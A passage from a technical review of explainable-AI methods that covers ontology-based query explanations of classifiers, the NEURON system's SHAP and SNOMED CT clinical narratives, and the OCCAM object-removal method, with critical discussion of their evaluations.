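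The certain answers are images 1 and 2, which are exactly the images the classifier labelled "domestic". The query therefore gives the rule that if an image depicts an animal and a household item, the classifier labels it "domestic". Without the ontology, no conjunctive query could pick out these two images, because they have no type of object in common.

Most queries fit less well, so Liartis and colleagues use three scores. If $A$ is the set of certain answers and $P$ is the set of samples that the classifier assigned to the class, then

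$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap P|}{|A|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap P|}{|P|},\qquad \text{degree}=\frac{|A\cap P|}{|A\cup P|}$$

| Query | Certain answers | Precision | Recall | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depicts a cat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| depicts an animal | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| depicts an animal and a household item | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A rule with a precision of 1 is "correct", which means only that it has no exceptions in the explanation dataset. An earlier workshop paper, *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers* (Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, 2021), calls a query with a precision of 1 an under-explanation and a query with a recall of 1 an over-explanation. "Depicts an animal" is an over-explanation. It supports the reverse rule that the classifier doesn't label an image "domestic" if the image's description doesn't imply an animal.

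### Why the search is expensive

Finding a query from its answers is called query reverse engineering. Database researchers study it to help people who can't write a query but can give examples of the results they want. In this method, the classifier's outputs serve as the examples.

Trying every query is impossible, because there can be infinitely many, and finding the certain answers of just one can take exponential time. The main algorithm, KGrules-H, therefore starts from the samples in the class and works towards more general descriptions:

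1. A program first adds everything the ontology implies to each description, so that "elephant" becomes "elephant, animal".
2. KGrules-H writes the most specific query for each sample in the class, which contains everything known about that sample.
3. It picks the two most similar queries, judged by how many conditions in each have no counterpart in the other.
4. It merges them into one query that covers the samples of both.
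5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until one query is left, then returns all the merged queries.

To merge the queries for images 1 and 2, the algorithm pairs each object in one with each object in the other and keeps the labels each pair shares. Cat and elephant share "animal", and sofa and chair share "household item". The other two pairs share no labels, so the algorithm deletes them as redundant, which leaves the query above.

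This kind of merge produces the most specific query that covers both samples. If some conjunctive query matches a class exactly, the last merged query does too, because any query that covers the whole class also matches everything the merged query matches. But the number of object pairs multiplies with each merge, so ten images with five objects each produce $5^{10}$ combinations, or nearly ten million. Deleting redundant objects helps, but finding the shortest equivalent query is intractable in general, so the algorithm removes only the redundancy it can find by comparing objects two at a time.

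Liartis and colleagues offer two shortcuts that lack the guarantee. The first discards any merged query that exceeds a size limit. The second pairs each object with at most one object in the other query, at each step choosing the pair that preserves the most conditions.

KGrules-H ignores samples outside the class when it merges queries. Those samples are used only later, when a program scores the finished queries. ReEx stops generalizing when a term covers too much of the other classes, but KGrules-H has no such check. The user has to choose from a list of queries ordered roughly from specific to general.

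How general a rule is also depends on which samples the dataset contains. If the ontology has "mammal" between "cat" and "animal", images 1 and 2 produce a rule about mammals. Adding an image of a parrot and a lamp that the classifier also labels "domestic" would change this to a rule about animals, although the classifier hasn't changed.

### A planted bias

The clearest test used CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated images of geometric shapes. Its creators gave two of the three classes an extra property in the training images:

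| Class | Defining objects | Extra property in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large cube, large cylinder | the large cube is gray |
| 2 | small metal cube, small sphere | the small sphere is metal |
| 3 | large blue sphere, small yellow sphere | none |

Liartis and colleagues trained ResNet34, a standard image-recognition network, on these images. It was 99.4% accurate on validation images with the same bias. On the test set, which has 750 images per class and lacks the bias, it recognised 736 images of class 2 and 748 of class 3, but only 118 of class 1.

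The test images and their descriptions served as the explanation dataset. These are some of the best queries that KGrules-H found:

| Predicted class | The image contains | Precision | Recall | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large gray cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1 | a large cube | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 2 | a metal cube and a small metal object | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
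| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The top query for class 1 includes the planted color, gray. To see how much the color mattered, the researchers deleted "gray" from the query. The shorter query fitted 655 images, of which the network assigned 108 to class 1. Those 108 include all 83 images that fitted the original query. Of the other 572 images, the network assigned only 25, or 4%, to class 1. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the gray cube, especially since the training images encouraged it to.

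Deleting "large metal object" instead improved the rule, which then covered 93 images, still without exceptions. The search had kept this superfluous condition because merging preserves everything the samples share.

Exceptions can also be informative. The query for class 3 is the class's actual definition, and it has two exceptions. Both are images that contain a large gray cube, and the network assigned them to class 1.

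Liartis and colleagues also conclude that the network attends more to cubes than to cylinders, because the query that covers all 125 images the network assigned to class 1 mentions a large cube but no large cylinder. This evidence is weak. Of those images, 118 really belong to class 1 and so contain both shapes by definition, which means that at most seven misclassified images account for the query's omission of a large cylinder.

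### Giraffes on a desert road

Another experiment looked for a bias that nobody had planted. The classifier was a ResNet50 network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The explanation dataset came from Visual Genome, whose photographs have detailed descriptions of their objects and how these relate. WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings, served as the ontology. The researchers chose two classes that the network often confused, "desert road" and "desert sand", and kept the 273 photographs for which the network's top prediction was one of the two.

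For "desert road", the query with the highest degree was "depicts an animal", with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.84. For "desert sand", it was a road together with an "instrumentality" (a broad WordNet term that includes vehicles and tools), with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.56. The network therefore tended to choose "desert sand" for photographs with roads and "desert road" for photographs with animals. The scores imply that it chose "desert road" for about 72% of the photographs with an animal and 19% of the rest.

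One of the correct rules for "desert road" included a giraffe. The researchers checked some photographs with Score-CAM, which uses a network's internal layers to produce heat maps. The maps they show mostly highlight animals in "desert road" photographs, and roads and vehicles in "desert sand" ones. The researchers suspect that some training photographs had the wrong labels.

A person would have had to inspect many heat maps to notice this pattern, so the query was a useful lead. But it describes only a choice between two classes. The dataset excluded every animal photograph that the network placed in one of the other 363 classes, so the query doesn't show that animals generally cause the network to classify a photograph as "desert road".

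### Long rules for mushrooms and low recall for digits

The other two experiments show weaknesses in the search. One compared KGrules-H with methods that need no ontology, using the Mushroom dataset, which describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 features such as cap shape. Fidelity was the share of held-out mushrooms on which the rules agreed with a neural network.

| Samples used to find rules | KGrules-H | RuleMatrix | Skope-rules |
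|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.70% | 94.53% | 97.01% |
| 600 | 99.60% | 99.43% | 98.52% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 96.85% |

With enough samples, KGrules-H matched or beat the other two. However, its rules had 13 to 14 conditions on average, while theirs had one or two. Since KGrules-H starts from complete descriptions, it can leave in many conditions that a reader doesn't need.

For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a program described 250 images as sets of intersecting lines. The best correct rule for the digit 1 covered only two of the 30 images that the network had classified as a 1. A typical 1 is a single line, and many other digits contain a similar line. The rule would have to add "and no other lines", but conjunctive queries can't express negation. Liartis and colleagues plan to add negation but expect it to be difficult. A line missing from a description may still be in the image,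 so the description alone wouldn't establish that a digit has no other lines.

### When several queries fit the same outputs

The scores depend only on which samples a query returns, so two queries that return the same samples always get the same scores. Suppose images 1 and 2 were taken indoors and images 3 and 4 in a garden. "Taken indoors" then fits the classifier's outputs as well as "an animal and a household item", and the classifier may be responding to the light. If nobody recorded where the images were taken, the better explanation can't appear among the candidates.

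Liartis and colleagues give a similar example for coughs. If every recording of a patient with a sore throat is also short, we can't tell from the data whether the classifier responds to the illness or to the length of the recording. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee a link between the concepts in a rule and what the classifier uses, and they mention that another researcher calls this kind of explanation a "summary of predictions", which fits the evidence better. The giraffes may present the same problem, since they often stand on dry grass. For one photograph that the network labelled "desert road", the heat map highlighted mostly the grass.

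When properties occur together in the dataset, adding samples helps only if the new ones separate them, such as an image of an elephant beside a chair outdoors, or of an empty living room. The result for gray cubes is convincing because the test images include large cubes in other colors. Liartis and colleagues compare a good explanation dataset to an exam carefully put together by experts. Those experts have to do much of the work of ruling out rival explanations. Another option is to change the inputs, as the OCCAM system does by removing objects from images.

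Queries can also fit by chance, and the researchers point out that a richer vocabulary makes it more likely that some query separates the classes perfectly without holding for new samples. The desert experiment had 1,155 concepts and 226 relations for 273 photographs, and the most precise query for "desert road" combined five conditions and covered 16 of the photographs. Only the Mushroom experiment tested rules on held-out samples. A simple check would be to shuffle the classifier's answers among the samples, repeat the search many times, and count how often it finds an equally good query.

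### The smallest conceptual edit

Counterfactual explanations, such as REASONX's contrastive examples, describe changes that would lead to a different answer. Liartis and colleagues plan to extend their framework to counterfactuals, where the change could be an edit to concepts, such as replacing a tree with a chair.

*Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) formally defines counterfactuals for description logics. Given a knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$, an item $x$ and a concept $C$, an altered knowledge base $\mathcal{K}'$ is a candidate if "$x$ is a $C$" follows from exactly one of $\mathcal{K}$ and $\mathcal{K}'$. The counterfactual is the candidate with the fewest changes. Here, logical reasoning determines whether $x$ belongs to $C$, so editing the recorded facts is enough to change the answer.

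For a classifier of photographs, replacing "tree" with "chair" in the description of image 3 doesn't produce a new photograph to label. One solution is to search the explanation dataset for the sample in the other class with the most similar description. For both image 3 and image 4, this is image 2. The edit is to replace the tree with a chair for image 3, and the table with an elephant for image 4. An ontology can determine the size of an edit, as it does in Doctor XAI's distance between diagnoses, so that swapping a sofa for a chair counts as a smaller change than swapping it for an elephant.

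Both samples in such a pair are real, and the classifier has labelled both. But two photographs differ in far more than their recorded objects, so a single pair is weak evidence that the edit caused the change in label. The evidence would be stronger if the same edit separated many pairs with different backgrounds and lighting.

### New inputs and Papi's proposal

A peer reviewer objected that people want explanations for new inputs, which lack the semantic descriptions the query method needs. If a doctor had already described every cough, there would be less need for the classifier. Liartis and colleagues replied that local explanations serve to explain new inputs, whereas their method describes the classifier's behaviour as a whole.

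The reply is fair, but it limits what the method can do for a patient. Someone would have to describe the new recording to find out which rules apply to it. Even then, a rule with no exceptions in the explanation dataset could be wrong about this recording.

Papi's *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models* proposes a framework that could derive the descriptions from the classifier's own features. Papi presented this research plan at a database symposium in Italy in June 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings in March 2026. The framework has a data layer for the features, an ontology for expert knowledge, and a mapping between the two. In Papi's example, the mapping links the condition $a_1(x)+a_2(x)\le 3$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are features, to the concept "student". Every new input that meets the condition would automatically count as a student.

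For a single input, Papi defines an explanation as a formula in the ontology's vocabulary. The input must be one of the formula's certain answers, and the classifier must give all of those answers the same class. This resembles a correct rule in Liartis and colleagues' method, except that it has to cover the input. The definition doesn't require every condition to be necessary, so an explanation could include a superfluous one like "large metal object".

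The results so far are theoretical, and the proposal includes no experiments. In a 2024 workshop paper, Papi and three colleagues gave algorithms for finding and checking explanations under strict assumptions, such as that every feature has a finite set of possible values. They proved that checking an explanation is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Papi was working on extending the framework to ontologies that can include specific values, which most practical knowledge would require.

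The mapping will probably be the hardest part for images and sound. A formula over pixels that is true exactly when a picture shows an elephant would be an elephant classifier. Papi suggests using the decision functions of trained models in mappings, but the explanation would then be only as reliable as those models. The approach looks more practical for tables of data, such as loan applications, where a short formula can often define a concept.

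## NEURON: clinical narratives from SHAP values and SNOMED CT

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of the same name to predict whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and to explain the predictions. In Papi's framework, a condition on numerical features can place an input under a concept. NEURON uses a simple version of this for hospital measurements, with thresholds from medical publications. For example, a blood urea nitrogen level of at least 43 mg/dL counts as high. A large language model then turns the measurements, their SHAP values and other medical information into a short report.

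The ontology is SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical concepts linked by "is a" relations. It provides extra input features for the classifier and text for the language model. These two uses need separate evidence, because an ontology can make predictions more accurate without making them easier to explain.

### Adding SNOMED CT to the predictor

The data come from MIMIC-IV, the database that Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues also used in their 2023 follow-up to Doctor XAI. The NEURON researchers selected 13,659 adult cases with a diagnosis code for acute heart failure, of which 2,103 (15%) ended in death. After removing cases with too many missing values, they trained the classifiers on 9,294 intensive care stays and tested them on 3,951, with no patient in both sets.

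The basic version of each classifier uses 18 features from the first 24 hours of intensive care:

- age and urine output
- seven blood values: the lowest white blood cell count, the lowest urea nitrogen (a waste product that the kidneys remove), the lowest and highest anion gap (which rises when acids build up), and three measures of clotting
- five vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, two blood pressure readings and the lowest oxygen saturation
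- whether the patient received dobutamine, dopamine, norepinephrine or phenylephrine, which support the heart or blood pressure

NEURON uses SNOMED CT to add two kinds of feature. The first is an embedding, a list of 32 numbers that summarises all the SNOMED codes for a hospital admission. To build it, Node2Vec takes random walks along SNOMED's "is a" links and gives similar lists to concepts that often appear near each other on these walks. NEURON then averages the lists for the admission's codes, giving more weight to codes that are rare in other admissions. The second is a count of the admission's codes in each broader category.

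The researchers compared four types of classifier by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Classifier | 18 features | With embedding | With embedding and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Neural network (MLP) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
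| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The gain from the first column to the last was modest but statistically significant for all four classifiers. But of the patients who died, XGBoost identified 20% without the ontology and 18% with it, at the cutoff the researchers used.

The gain may have little to do with the ontology's structure. SNOMED codes add diagnoses that the 18 features leave out, and a plain list of those codes might have helped as much, but the comparison did not include one. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, got a similar improvement, from 0.74 to 0.76, without an ontology. They predicted which psychiatric patients would return to an emergency department, and added features that a language model had extracted from free text.

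Hospitals assign the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV for billing, after discharge. If NEURON's SNOMED codes derive from them, the classifier's input includes complications that began after the first 24 hours, which would not be known when a doctor needs the prediction.

### Thirty-two numbers without names

SHAP can give each of the embedding's 32 numbers an attribution, but nobody can translate the result into medical terms. Node2Vec spreads every concept across all 32 numbers, so no single number stands for kidney disease or pneumonia. Rotating all the concepts' embeddings together would change the individual numbers without changing how close any two concepts are, so each number has no meaning of its own.

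Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore combine the 32 attributions into one "latent" driver. This keeps meaningless entries out of the explanation but hides most of what the ontology contributed to the prediction. In the table above, the embedding accounts for at least half of the gain in AUC for every classifier. Only the category counts have names a doctor could read. If a patient's diagnoses raise the predicted risk through the embedding, the explanation can't show which diagnosis was responsible.

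One could recover the information by removing a single SNOMED code from the patient's record, recalculating the embedding and the counts, and querying the classifier again. The change in predicted risk would then be attributable to a named diagnosis. Removing related codes together, as Doctor XAI does, would avoid underestimating the effect of a condition that several codes describe.

### From SHAP values to a report

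NEURON produces an explanation in five steps:

1. SHAP calculates the attributions. The researchers used Kernel SHAP for three of the classifiers and a faster version that reads the decision trees directly for XGBoost, so only the first three explanations are model-agnostic.
2. A program ranks the features by the size of their SHAP values and uses the sign to record whether each one raised or lowered the predicted risk.
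3. The program compares the patient's measurements with a table of thresholds from the medical literature, such as an oxygen saturation of 91% or lower.
4. A search retrieves SNOMED concepts and clinical notes for the same intensive care stay. A list of permitted concepts keeps out those that don't apply to the patient.
5. A language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, receives all this material in a fixed prompt and writes the report.

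Retrieval-augmented generation adds retrieved documents to a language model's prompt, which should make the model less likely to invent facts. To reduce that risk further, Python code writes the parts about SHAP drivers and patient measurements before the language model receives them.

NEURON's thresholds meet a need reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, where cardiovascular professionals who saw SHAP charts asked for normal ranges and threshold values, and one admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value is. But the thresholds come from other studies and may differ from what the classifier learned. For example, the average urea nitrogen level in the cohort is 36 mg/dL, so the classifier may well raise the risk for a patient with a level of 40, although NEURON's threshold is 43. The urine output threshold is even harder to apply, because it is defined as less than 0.5 millilitres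 per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours, and the 18 features include neither body weight nor hourly values.

The prompt has a separate section for each source:

| Section | Content | Evidence about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | features ranked by SHAP | yes |
| B | measurements, their status and their effects | the effects only |
| C | SNOMED concepts for the patient | none, unless a category count has its own SHAP value |
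| D | general clinical knowledge | none |
| E | the patient's notes | none |

A closing synthesis combines the five sections and relates them to the patient's risk of death. The separate sections make it fairly easy to see where a statement came from, but the synthesis merges them. The prompt also forbids any mention of SHAP, attributions or the model's internal workings, which makes the synthesis easier for a doctor to read but harder to check.

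### High urea nitrogen and cardiorenal syndrome

Chandrasekaran and colleagues print one synthesis. It describes a patient with several risk factors and ends with two recommendations. Its statements need different kinds of support:

| Topic | What SHAP and the measurements can support | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen | The level is high and raised the predicted risk | It suggests cardiorenal syndrome, in which heart and kidney disease make each other worse |
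| Urine output | Output is low and raised the predicted risk | The kidneys are receiving too little blood |
| Oxygen saturation | Saturation is low and raised the predicted risk | Fluid in the lungs is the likely cause |
| Acute respiratory failure | Nothing directly, as it isn't one of the 18 features | The patient has this condition, which complicates the case |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Monitor the kidneys and fluid balance more closely, and increase breathing support |

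The statements in the right-hand column may all be medically sound, but they may not reflect what the classifier learned. A doctor who sees high urea nitrogen and low urine output in a patient with heart failure would probably consider cardiorenal syndrome. But urea nitrogen also rises with dehydration or internal bleeding, and the classifier may have learned only that patients with high levels die more often, whatever the cause. The SHAP value for urea nitrogen would be the same in each case. The recommendations have even less basis in the classifier, which predicts death but has not learned which treatments prevent it.

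The synthesis doesn't show whether acute respiratory failure influenced the prediction, through the embedding or a category count, or whether the language model simply found the condition in the patient's records.

Other researchers restrict the language model more tightly. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, the model receives only predicted probabilities and SHAP values, and is instructed not to add diagnoses, treatment advice or causal claims. A report written under these rules could mention high urea nitrogen but not cardiorenal syndrome. This makes the report a safer description of the classifier but leaves more of the interpretation to the doctor. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, recommends recording which SHAP features, thresholds and knowledge entries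 contributed to each generated statement. With such a record, NEURON could keep the diagnosis and show readers that it came from medical knowledge.

### Ratings from another language model

To evaluate the narratives, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared them with a plain text version of the SHAP results. A second language model, gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, rated both on a scale from 0 to 1. No clinicians took part. The table shows averages over 30 runs.

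| Rating | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Overall | 0.558 | 0.807 |

"Sensemaking" is how well the text identifies the important features and organises them into an interpretation. The narratives scored far higher on this than the lists, as one would expect of connected prose. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the classifier's inputs and drivers without inventing causes. The faithfulness scores differ by only 0.008, with standard deviations of 0.138 and 0.171. The overall score is the average of the other four, so faithfulness contributes 0.002 of the narratives' overall lead of 0.249.

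The SHAP text's faithfulness score is suspiciously low, because a text that only lists attributions leaves little room for invented causes and should score close to 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that variation between runs may have affected the score, because the SHAP text used newly sampled attributions each time while the narratives used a fixed set. But the new attributions closely resembled the fixed ones, so the rating may instead be a poor measure of faithfulness.

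The 30 runs also used the same patient's data for the narratives, so the averages show how much the ratings vary when the language model writes about the same case again, but not how well NEURON works for other patients.

Two measures compare the narratives with SHAP more directly. The features mentioned in the narratives accounted for 94.2% of the total size of the most important SHAP values. This calculation leaves out the embedding, so a narrative could reach 100% without covering a strong driver of the prediction. The stricter measure, narrative completeness, counts a feature only if the narrative gives its name, its value and the correct direction of its effect. The average was 0.718, so more than a quarter of the required items had something missing or wrong.

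Neither measure penalises added information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the language model still included information it couldn't have derived from its input, despite explicit rules and five sources. A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, was worse, and in some runs its narratives said that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed neither. The researchers recommend using the narratives alongside SHAP rather than in its place. Counting the unsupported statements in each narrative would show how serious the problem is with the larger model.

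Language models may be able to judge clinical writing roughly as clinicians do. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate 90 reports that GPT-4o wrote about intensive care patients. The agreement between the model's ratings and the clinicians' was 0.979, where 1 is perfect. However, the reports came from three prompts of very different quality, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

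The same study shows that a report can earn a high rating even when its writer has no information about the classifier, so such ratings reveal little about the classifier. Yeh and colleagues generated reports with and without the classifier's predicted risk and SHAP values, and Claude rated them out of 100. With the most elaborate prompt, reports written from the patient's measurements alone scored 88.6, and adding the risk and SHAP values raised this to 89.8. The largest gain with any prompt was from 72.3 to 77.6. NEURON's evaluation has no equivalent comparison, so it's unclear how much of the narratives' score depends on SHAP, SNOMED CT or the language model's general medical knowledge.

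### Whether readers rely on narratives correctly

Good ratings would matter less if the narratives led doctors to accept wrong predictions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to survey clinicians, but a survey may not show whether this happens. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an earlier experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, found no correlation between how useful doctors considered a simple feature-based explanation and whether it changed their prescriptions.

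The best evidence on correct reliance concerns related kinds of text. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Supporting citations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right:

| | Without supporting citation | With supporting citation |
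|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

NEURON's narratives may have a similar effect, since they present a prediction alongside clinical notes and established medical facts. Those facts can be correct even when the prediction is wrong.

A study of skin disease diagnosis had more mixed results. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model increased confidence even when the model was wrong, and that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. Digital Health Insights adds that the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and that physicians' confidence matched their correctness better with the explanations.

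*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested narratives written from SHAP values, but with language models as the readers. The narratives explained a model that forecasts a household's electricity use, not a classifier. In one task, the readers estimated the size of a forecast's error. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a narrative. The narratives didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they appeared to make the readers worse at recognising unreliable forecasts for unusual inputs. The method used to write them had earned high quality ratings in an earlier study. People may react differently.

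Chandrasekaran and colleagues also want to let clinicians discuss a prediction with the system. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* tested language models that explained predictions of death in hospital, and found that the models often reversed their position when a user doubted them. Reasoning models were somewhat more stable. A doctor who questions a correct explanation could therefore get a different one, even though the classifier's prediction and its SHAP values haven't changed.

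## OCCAM: removing objects from images and querying the results

NEURON's language model receives medical facts along with the SHAP values, so parts of its reports have no basis in the classifier. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for image classifiers in which a language model also writes the final report, but the material comes from experiments on the classifier. The system removes one object at a time from a photograph and records how the classifier's confidence changes.

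For a photograph $x$ that the classifier assigns to the class $\hat y$, there are four steps:

1. Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, lists concepts it finds in the photograph. It has no fixed vocabulary, so the list can contain anything from "beak" to "tropical bird".
2. SAM 3, a segmentation model, marks the pixels that belong to each concept. If it can't find any, OCCAM discards the concept.
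3. LaMa, an inpainting model, removes the marked pixels and fills the gap to match the surroundings. It does this separately for each concept $k$, which produces one edited photograph $\tilde x_k$ per concept.
4. OCCAM submits the edited photographs to the classifier and scores each concept by the loss of confidence in the original class:

$$s_{x,k}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(\tilde x_k)$$

OCCAM needs only the classifier's outputs. It resembles LIME, which greys out patches of an image, but its regions have names. These come from Gemma 3, which has no access to the classifier, whereas people had to type them in for Rabold's LIME-Aleph. If the classifier relies on something that Gemma 3 doesn't name or SAM 3 can't outline, such as the sepia tone in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, OCCAM never tests it.

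### A photograph of a macaw

The paper's main example is a photograph that a classifier labels "macaw", a kind of parrot, with a probability of 45%. Gemma 3 proposes four concepts: eye, beak, feathers and macaw. The overview figure appears to give these probabilities after each removal:

| Removed | Probability of "macaw" | Score (percentage points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 45% | | |
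| eye | 56% | −11 | 0% |
| beak | 45% | 0 | 0% |
| feathers | 14% | 31 | 69% |
| macaw | 0.02% | 45 | nearly 100% |

The relative drop is the score divided by the original probability, with any increase counted as zero. It averages 42% over the four concepts.

The last row is unsurprising because a photograph without the bird no longer shows a macaw. Feathers cover most of a bird, so removing them probably deletes many of the same pixels. The first row is stranger because there is no obvious reason why a macaw should be easier to recognise without its eye. Editing a small region can evidently move the output by 11 points in an unexpected direction, so one shouldn't read much into a single score of that size.

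### From scores to a graph

OCCAM repeats this for a whole dataset and stores the results as a knowledge graph with four kinds of node:

| Node | Example | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Class | macaw | to the images that the classifier assigned to it |
| Image | photograph 1 | to its predicted class and its concepts |
| Concept | feathers | to the images in which SAM 3 found it |
| Evidence | the removal of feathers from photograph 1 | to that image and that concept |

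OCCAM needs evidence nodes because each score applies to one object in one photograph. Removing feathers may affect the classifier's output for some photographs but not others, so OCCAM can't attach a single score to "feathers". Each evidence node also stores the mask and the edited photograph.

A user can then query the graph in SPARQL, a standard graph query language. The example query selects the class "macaw", groups the evidence by concept, and returns the number of images and the average drop in probability for each concept. If removing feathers lowered the probability by 69% in the photograph above and by 40% and 80% in two others, the query would return "feathers, 3 images, 63%".

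A language model turns these results into a report. In the macaw report, the classifier appears to rely most on "parrot", "avian", "tropical_bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and very little on the beak and the eye. According to the report, this suggests that the classifier doesn't primarily use the shape of the beak or eye, which people might consider typical of macaws.

The first half of this is less informative than it looks, because all five terms probably refer to much the same region, the bird itself, which Gemma 3 described differently in different photographs. The relations that Russo and colleagues list connect concepts to images and evidence but not to each other, so "parrot" and "avian" remain separate entries. Liartis and colleagues' method could have used WordNet to establish that a macaw is a parrot and a parrot is a bird, and a query could then have combined the results.

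The second half doesn't follow from the numbers. A beak is much smaller than a bird, and the classifier may use the beak but still recognize the bird without it when the rest is visible. OCCAM records the area of each mask, so a query could at least compare concepts of similar size.

### Larger drops than CE-FAM

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), a method for showing which concepts a classifier uses and where they are in an image. CE-FAM isn't model-agnostic, because it combines the activation maps inside a neural network into a heat map for each concept.

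To compare the methods, the researchers removed the regions that each one identified and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. They used 15,380 images from Broden, a collection with labels for objects, parts, colours and materials.

| Classifier | Average drop: CE-FAM | Average drop: OCCAM | Largest drop: CE-FAM | Largest drop: OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.18% | 47.19% | 84.14% | 93.89% |
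| ResNet18 | 49.12% | 51.82% | 87.78% | 95.93% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.20% | 49.66% | 87.04% | 96.24% |

OCCAM leads on both the average drop, which covers all the concepts in an image, and the largest drop, which covers only the most influential one. It also found usable regions in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

But the comparison doesn't adjust for region size. A method that outlines whole objects will usually cause larger drops than one that outlines parts of them, even if both describe the classifier equally well. The largest drop also tends to grow with the number of concepts tried. Because increases count as zero, edits that moved the confidence up and down at random would still produce a positive average. Removing random regions of the same size would show how much of the 47% for ResNet50 is due to the choice of concepts.

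### Locating the labelled object

Another test used 12,419 images from ImageNet-S, each with an outline of the labelled object. The first measure is the share of a method's heat map that lies inside the outline. The second, region accuracy, compares the most highlighted pixels with the outline at many thresholds, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. The third, the hit rate, is the share of cases with a region accuracy above 0.5.

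| Classifier | Share inside: CE-FAM | Share inside: OCCAM | Region accuracy: CE-FAM | Region accuracy: OCCAM | Hit rate: CE-FAM | Hit rate: OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| ResNet18 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

OCCAM wins clearly on ResNet18 and loses on all three measures on ViT-B/16. On ResNet50, it has the highest share inside the outline but the lowest region accuracy of the four methods tested (the others are CLIP-Dissect, WWW and CE-FAM). Kuroki and Yamasaki consider region accuracy the better measure, because a heat map can have a high share inside the outline while highlighting only a small part of the object. Russo and colleagues call their results "competitive or superior", which is fair given that the other methods need access to the network's internals.

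OCCAM's scores are the same for both ResNets and barely change for ViT-B/16, which suggests that they depend mainly on SAM 3. For each image, the researchers chose the concept whose name was most similar to the correct label, so the test largely measures whether SAM 3 can outline an object when given roughly the right name. They also combined the outlines with Grad-CAM to make them comparable with heat maps. Grad-CAM requires access to the classifier's internals, but OCCAM doesn't need it to explain a classifier.

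### Removing three concepts from CLIP models

CLIP models classify an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. Russo and colleagues tested four of them, along with SigLIP, a similar model. They ranked concepts by their size-adjusted influence on each model and selected the top three. They removed the third most influential concept first, then the second as well, and finally all three.

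| Accuracy after removing | No concepts | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four CLIP models | 0.64–0.77 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.11–0.13 | 0.07–0.08 |
| SigLIP | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Every model loses about two-thirds of its accuracy after the first removal, even though this removes the least influential of the three concepts. The removed regions clearly contain much of the information the models rely on. Removing random regions of the same size would again be a useful comparison, since any classifier fails if too little of the object remains.

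Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP holds up better because it relies on more of the image. That may be true, but each model had its own three concepts, so SigLIP may have lost smaller or less important regions.

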